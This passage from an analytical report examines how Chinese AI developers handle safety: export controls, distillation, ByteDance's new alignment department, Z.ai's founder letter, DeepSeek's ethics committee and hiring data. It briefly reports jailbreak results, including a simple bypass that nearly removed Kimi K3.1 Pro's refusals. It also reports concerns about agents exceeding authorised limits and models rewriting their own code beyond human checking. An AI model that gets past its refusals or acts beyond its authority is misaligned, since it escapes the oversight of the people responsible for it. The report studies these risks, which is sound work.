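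Since tests are cheap, the controls probably limit the capabilities of Chinese models more than they limit how much developers test them. But the effect on capabilities may not last long. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits only four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Graylin thinks the controls do burden Chinese companies, but that tightening them further brings less benefit as those companies adapt.

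The controls also affect cooperation. Some of Graylin's contacts supported an international standard for safety evaluation, like the inspection system for nuclear energy, but doubted the United States would keep an agreement. A Chinese developer that sees American safety arguments as an excuse to withhold chips may be less willing to let American testers examine an unreleased model.

### Distillation

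Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can ease some of the shortage because the developer doesn't have to discover good answers by trial and error. Companies often do this with their own models, as DeepSeek did for V4. The dispute with American companies is about copying from their models without permission.

The student model can learn to refuse dangerous requests if the teacher's answers include such refusals. A developer that copies mainly solutions to programming problems will collect very few of them. The filters around the teacher's service do not carry over, because they are not part of its answers.

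Evidence on both possibilities is indirect. Alibaba's Qwen team found that models with refusal training seldom give dangerous answers, so asking such a teacher dangerous questions would yield mostly refusals and safe answers, which could make the student safer. OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek copied ChatGPT without its guardrails suggests the opposite, but a missing guardrail doesn't show where a model's training data came from.

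In DeepSeek's own jailbreak tests, R1 did far worse than V3, although the two share a base model. This shows how much later training can affect a model's safety. R1's training combined worked examples with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. But it suggests that a student model could inherit some refusals from its teacher and then lose them as its developer trains it further.

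A simple bypass almost eliminated Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals, which is also hard to interpret. The model may have copied the wording of a teacher model's refusals without learning to recognise danger in other forms, or its own developer may have rushed its refusal training.

American companies and politicians want to stop unauthorised distillation. Anthropic lists disrupting it alongside tighter chip controls, and in November the House committees recommended punishing illicit copying. If they succeed, Chinese developers will need more computing power to reach the same ability, which would leave less for safety experiments. They would also have to write their own examples of good refusals or generate them with their own models. But their models might improve more slowly, which would give testers more time.

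A crackdown could also remove a tool that developers use for safety testing. DeepSeek had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the answers in its safety test of R1. A Chinese developer without access to American models could use Qwen3Guard or another open model as the judge, though it might miss different problems than GPT-4o would. American companies could allow safety testing while blocking distillation, but they would struggle to tell the two apart, because both involve sending a model many prompts and saving its answers.

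## Leadership, safety teams and company culture

Z.ai loses money and is on the US Entity List, yet it has done more visible safety work than ByteDance, whose AI lab had no separate safety department until October 2026. The people who run the two companies may account for some of the difference. Cultural explanations are easy to misuse, because anyone who already knows how a company behaved can describe a culture to match. They are more useful when they rest on evidence outsiders can check, such as who is responsible for safety, whom that person reports to, how many people the company is hiring, and what its leaders and staff write.

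### ByteDance's safety department

Seed, the lab that builds ByteDance's Doubao models, told its staff in October 2026 that it was setting up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Alignment means making a model act as people intend, and preparedness means planning for a model's dangerous abilities before they cause harm. Yan Lin leads the department and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). Seed is moving its Responsible AI team and some of its Chat team into the department.

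Yan can take an objection straight to Wu, who is in charge of ByteDance's models, but Yan is not independent of him. If Yan wanted to delay a launch and Wu did not, Wu would presumably win, since the reports on the department mention no outside committee that could overrule him.

ByteDance's new department will write specifications for how models should behave, test and train them for safety, build protective systems and monitor risks. It will also work on keeping agents within the limits people have authorised, and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) adds that it will prepare for unforeseen threats. China's content standard doesn't cover weapons risks or agents that exceed their authority, so ByteDance did not need this department to complete filing.

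Seed advertised ten research posts in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. It promised the safety team computing power and other resources comparable to those of the teams that build its most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). If ByteDance keeps that promise, the team could do the compute-heavy part of safety work, which is training different versions of a model and comparing them. But "comparable" could mean comparable per researcher, in which case a small team would still get far less in total.

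ByteDance's Seed team argued in its recruitment post that safety and alignment will determine whether companies can deploy models at scale. This commercial argument gives ByteDance more reason to work on agents than on weapons risks.

Yan, the new head of weapons risks, previously worked on alignment for Doubao. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, explains that this work affects the quality of a chatbot's answers, the values they express and whether they comply with the rules. Yan's previous job was therefore partly about content safety, but it didn't provide knowledge of biology and chemistry. Seed says it will work with universities and independent testers, who could supply that knowledge.

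The newspaper The Paper, which first reported the story, called Seed the first frontier lab in China with such a department. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a department, because the Future of Life Institute had already credited Z.ai and Alibaba with dedicated safety teams.

### The other department with "safety" in its name

ByteDance had created another department two months earlier. TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) describes a top-level unit for AI data and safety, equal in rank to Seed and to Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

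The unit grew out of a global data team that ByteDance set up in 2023. It finds, generates and cleans data for the company's models, sets standards and checks quality. These are all data jobs, so the unit's name is weak evidence of new safety work. Cleaning could include removing dangerous material before training, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the report doesn't mention this. To get such material removed, Yan's researchers might need the cooperation of Wang's department, which is outside Seed.

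Both appointments fit ByteDance's origins as a content platform. The company has employed people to moderate videos and comments for years, and it put a manager with that background in charge of a safety department. That experience is less useful for controlling agents, and the October department's focus on agents suggests that Seed's leaders recognized this.

### Z.ai's founder and his letter

Z.ai came out of a university laboratory. Its founder, Tang Jie, is a professor of computer science at Tsinghua. In a letter to staff dated 11 July 2026, he traced the company's methods back 20 years to an academic search engine that his group ran on one desktop computer.

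In the letter, Tang announced a two-year plan with four priorities: tasks that take weeks or longer, independent agents, models that train themselves, and safety governance, which he said he most wanted to stress. He rejected adding safety measures to a finished model, and said Z.ai builds ethics, social norms and Chinese law into the model's values during training. He also promised resources on the scale of ten billion for mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's decisions by examining its internal workings.

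Tang gave no currency for this figure. If he meant yuan, ten billion is more than ten times Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2026 and two-thirds of what the company hopes to raise in Shanghai. "Resources" could also include computing power and staff that Z.ai already has. Because Z.ai is listed, investors can compare its later accounts with the promise, though the accounts may not separate interpretability from other research.

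Another of the four priorities works against safety. Tang wants models to be able to rewrite their own code inside a secure sandbox so that human engineers no longer limit how fast the models improve, but this would also make it harder for humans to check each change. He wrote that work on superintelligence and work on controlling it must advance together, but he set no condition under which Z.ai would stop. He ended by telling staff that not reaching the summit would be failure. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes a later remark by Tang that self-improving AI will require international cooperation to keep the whole world safe.

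Tang also defended open models, arguing that real safety comes from many people building, sharing and checking the technology in public, not from barriers. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, noted that the timing was awkward because Reuters had just reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. Z.ai was one of the companies the Commerce Ministry had called in, so its founder had a business reason to argue that openness is safe.

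*智谱，害怕成为下一个MiniMax* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu, argues more cynically that Tang wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI) because he feared investors would start valuing Z.ai as an ordinary software company. It says this is also why he hardly mentioned coding, the business that had made the company's fortune. MiniMax's shares had just plunged after early investors became free to sell, and Z.ai's market value had fallen from a trillion Hong Kong dollars to about 730 billion.

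This explains the emphasis on AGI better than it explains the spending on interpretability, which will not bring in revenue soon. But talking about safety also makes a company sound more like OpenAI and Anthropic, and Z.ai would like a valuation closer to theirs.

Z.ai's earlier conduct is better evidence than the letter. It signed the Seoul pledge more than two years before its share price fell, and it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey when Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Five weeks after Tang praised openness, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks, so his general support for openness evidently did not rule out caution about a particular model. A university background may help explain why Z.ai publishes evaluations and answers questions, because academics get credit for both. However, the company did not publish the safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

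### DeepSeek puts research first

DeepSeek also thinks of itself as a research group. Its guide to how its models work describes the company as a team "dedicated to exploring AGI" with an open-source approach. Only one of the 47 jobs it was advertising in June 2026 was in sales, according to Wu and colleagues. It publishes long, detailed technical reports, but the ones on V4 contain no safety results, so a research culture doesn't guarantee safety disclosure. Researchers publish what they find interesting or what their company values, and for DeepSeek in April 2026 that was mainly how to train a strong model cheaply.

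SemiAnalysis looked for a public statement on AI safety by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and found none. This is weak evidence about his views, because he rarely speaks publicly about anything. He is, however, listed as an author on a paper about reward hacking.

DeepSeek's December policy gives more detail about who makes decisions. 程 reported that DeepSeek had not previously disclosed its ethics committee, so the committee could be new or could have existed when V4 came out. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee has a chair and two vice-chairs and can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews adds that staff who evaluate a model's safety must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. Nobody has reported a similar separation at ByteDance.

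The committee's power depends on how DeepSeek classifies a model. DeepSeek compares each model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones in each of its four areas of severe risk. If the model is weaker than the best open model in all four, DeepSeek can publish the weights under its standard procedures, without the committee's approval. Concordia AI found that the August version of V4 Pro was weaker than the best open model in every area it tested. If the policy had applied then and DeepSeek had agreed with those findings, it could have released that version without the committee's approval, even though the model had weak safeguards against jailbreaks.

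For stronger models, the committee relies on expert judgement because the policy sets no fixed numerical limits. Its members come from the model and product teams as well as from safety and legal, so some may be voting on their own team's launch. 刘 doubts that companies will follow their own safety rules when these conflict with commercial interests.

### A DeepSeek researcher on open models

Staff can hold strong views about risk that differ from those in safety policies. On 13 September 2026, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published a personal essay that spread widely in China. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make a model run fast on a chip, and he expects AI to match his work within a year. He wrote that he keeps working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped.

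Irene Zhang translated parts of the essay in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). Liu fears a future like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority. He wants frontier AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and says this is why he chose DeepSeek and has stayed. He doesn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic to provide this. He compares Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

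Liu's argument is also about preventing catastrophe, but the main danger he sees is a few companies gaining control of a very powerful technology. Publishing weights reduces that danger, although it increases the risk that a criminal gets help with a weapon. Someone who holds Liu's view could care deeply about the effects of AI and still regard a delay in releasing weights as harmful.

DeepSeek neither endorsed the essay nor asked Liu to take it down. Most of the comments Irene Zhang read on Chinese technology forums supported him, but people who comment on a viral post aren't a representative sample of China's AI researchers, let alone DeepSeek's staff. Less than three months later, DeepSeek set out conditions for withholding its strongest models, while repeating its commitment to open weights. If many of Liu's colleagues agree with him, DeepSeek may find the policy hardest to apply to the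 models they most want to share.

### Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax and Moonshot

Tencent made the most abrupt change. Up to mid-September 2026, SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only one of Tencent's 133 releases. Tencent has since published an 81-page system card, a long form of model card, for Hy4. The card includes independent evaluations of severe risks, and Thorbecke says no other major Chinese AI company had published one like it. Tencent's culture can hardly have changed so much in a few months. A manager may have changed the company's priorities, or staff may already have been doing such work without publishing it.

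Tencent and ByteDance both moderated users' posts as they grew. Their shared history as content platforms doesn't explain why one responded to new concerns about severe risk by writing a long document and the other by setting up a department.

MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, wrote to his staff on 10 July, the day before Tang did. Both companies had listed in January and faced the same worries about early investors selling their shares. National Business Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported that Yan will take no salary until MiniMax achieves AGI. He will give shares equal to 4% of the company to long-serving staff over four years, and another 1% to support the open-source community. At that week's share price, 1% was worth about HK$840 million.

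None of these expensive promises is about safety, whereas Tang made safety one of four priorities. Stock market pressure can't easily explain the difference, because both founders were under it in the same week. Their beliefs or their customers might explain it. Z.ai was already advertising for staff to sell to government bodies and state-owned energy and finance companies, which have more reason to want a dependable supplier than users of a companion app.

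More is known about Alibaba's organisation than about its leaders' views. The main evidence is the company's two-team arrangement for safety and the dispute between technical staff and managers over publishing weights. The dispute shows that staff could argue with managers over a release, but because it was about revenue, it does not show what would happen if they objected on safety grounds. Moonshot published its reasons for removing cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro but did not say who made the decision.

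| Developer | Who is responsible for safety | Evidence from leaders, staff or publications |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Yan Lin, who reports to the head of Seed | Ten research posts; promise of computing power |
| Z.ai | A safety team and an ethics committee | Tang Jie's letter; evaluation note for GLM-5.3 |
| DeepSeek | An ethics committee of at least seven | No known safety statement by Liang; Liu's essay on open models |
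| Alibaba | The Qwen team and a security team | Dispute between staff and managers over weights |
| Tencent | — | 81-page system card for Hy4 |
| MiniMax | — | Yan Junjie's letter on pay, shares and open source |
| Moonshot | — | Published reasons for removing cyber data |
| Baidu, StepFun | — | — |

A dash means that the question is unresolved.

### What job advertisements show

Job advertisements could reveal safety work that companies don't announce. Wu and colleagues collected 1,604 of them from Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai in June 2026. They compared the companies' hiring in eight areas, which included coding, companion apps, robots, cars and wearable devices but not safety.

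The companies may still have had safety jobs. The study was about business strategy, and a few safety posts would be easy to overlook. If ByteDance's ten posts had been open in June, they would have made up only 0.6% of the sample.

This method misses employees who change teams, as the first members of ByteDance's new department did. An engineer whose job title mentions only training may spend half the week teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. A company can also pay outsiders to do safety work, as DeepSeek paid Concordia AI. An advertisement for a safety researcher doesn't show whether the company filled the post or whether the new employee could delay a launch.

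The study shows that these companies recruit young people. Their advertisements asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at leading American labs. The Chinese average is 3.4 years if it includes only advertisements that state a figure. New graduates may find it harder to tell a founder that a model isn't ready, although they may also have less to lose by leaving. Either way, all six companies share this tendency, so it can't explain the differences between them.

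### Did beliefs or events come first?

Much of this activity followed events outside the companies, such as the security breach at Hugging Face and the publication of TC260's Framework 3.0. News of ByteDance's agent-focused department came 29 days after the framework was published. AsiaOne also linked the hiring to growing scrutiny of agents in China and the United States.

DeepSeek's policy appeared eight days after Concordia AI published its findings on V4 Pro. 刘 also places the policy in the context of American decisions. OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive proposed a speed limit on self-improving AI. Thorbecke reports that Chinese officials had meanwhile announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI.

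Z.ai, ByteDance, Moonshot, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek all took visible steps on safety between August and early December. Six company cultures are unlikely to have changed at the same time, so a common outside cause is more plausible. Attitudes reported in the summer also fit this explanation. After the World AI Conference in July, Asia Society judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain traction in China, and that cooperation against criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons had better prospects. But by December, ByteDance had created a department whose responsibilities include agents that exceed their authority, and DeepSeek had made loss of control one of its four risk areas.

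Some of the decisions must have begun earlier than the announcements suggest. DeepSeek had to hire Concordia AI and give it time to test the model before there were findings to react to. ByteDance's managers may have spent months planning to merge the teams. Z.ai's pledge and Alibaba's guard models also came before the incidents of 2026, so outside events can't explain all of these decisions.

Leadership may have had more influence on what each company did than on when it acted. The same news reached all of them, but Moonshot changed its training data, Tencent published test results and DeepSeek wrote rules for releasing weights. Practical reasons could explain some of these differences, since rules on weights matter more to DeepSeek than to ByteDance, which keeps its best models closed.

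Private conversations could help separate belief from reaction, but the published accounts rarely identify the company. Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution spoke to many researchers and company leaders in China in July and agreed not to name them or their employers. He came away thinking that Chinese safeguards were weaker than the best American ones, but that impression is little help in comparing DeepSeek's managers with Tencent's.

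Better evidence of conviction would be a decision that hurt the developer's business and that no regulator, customer or journalist had asked for, such as cancelling a launch after a bad test result. Z.ai's two-week delay probably did its business little harm, and Moonshot removed its cyber data only after outside testers had criticised Kimi K3. ByteDance's new department could provide clearer evidence if Yan recommends holding back a Doubao model that Wu wants to launch.
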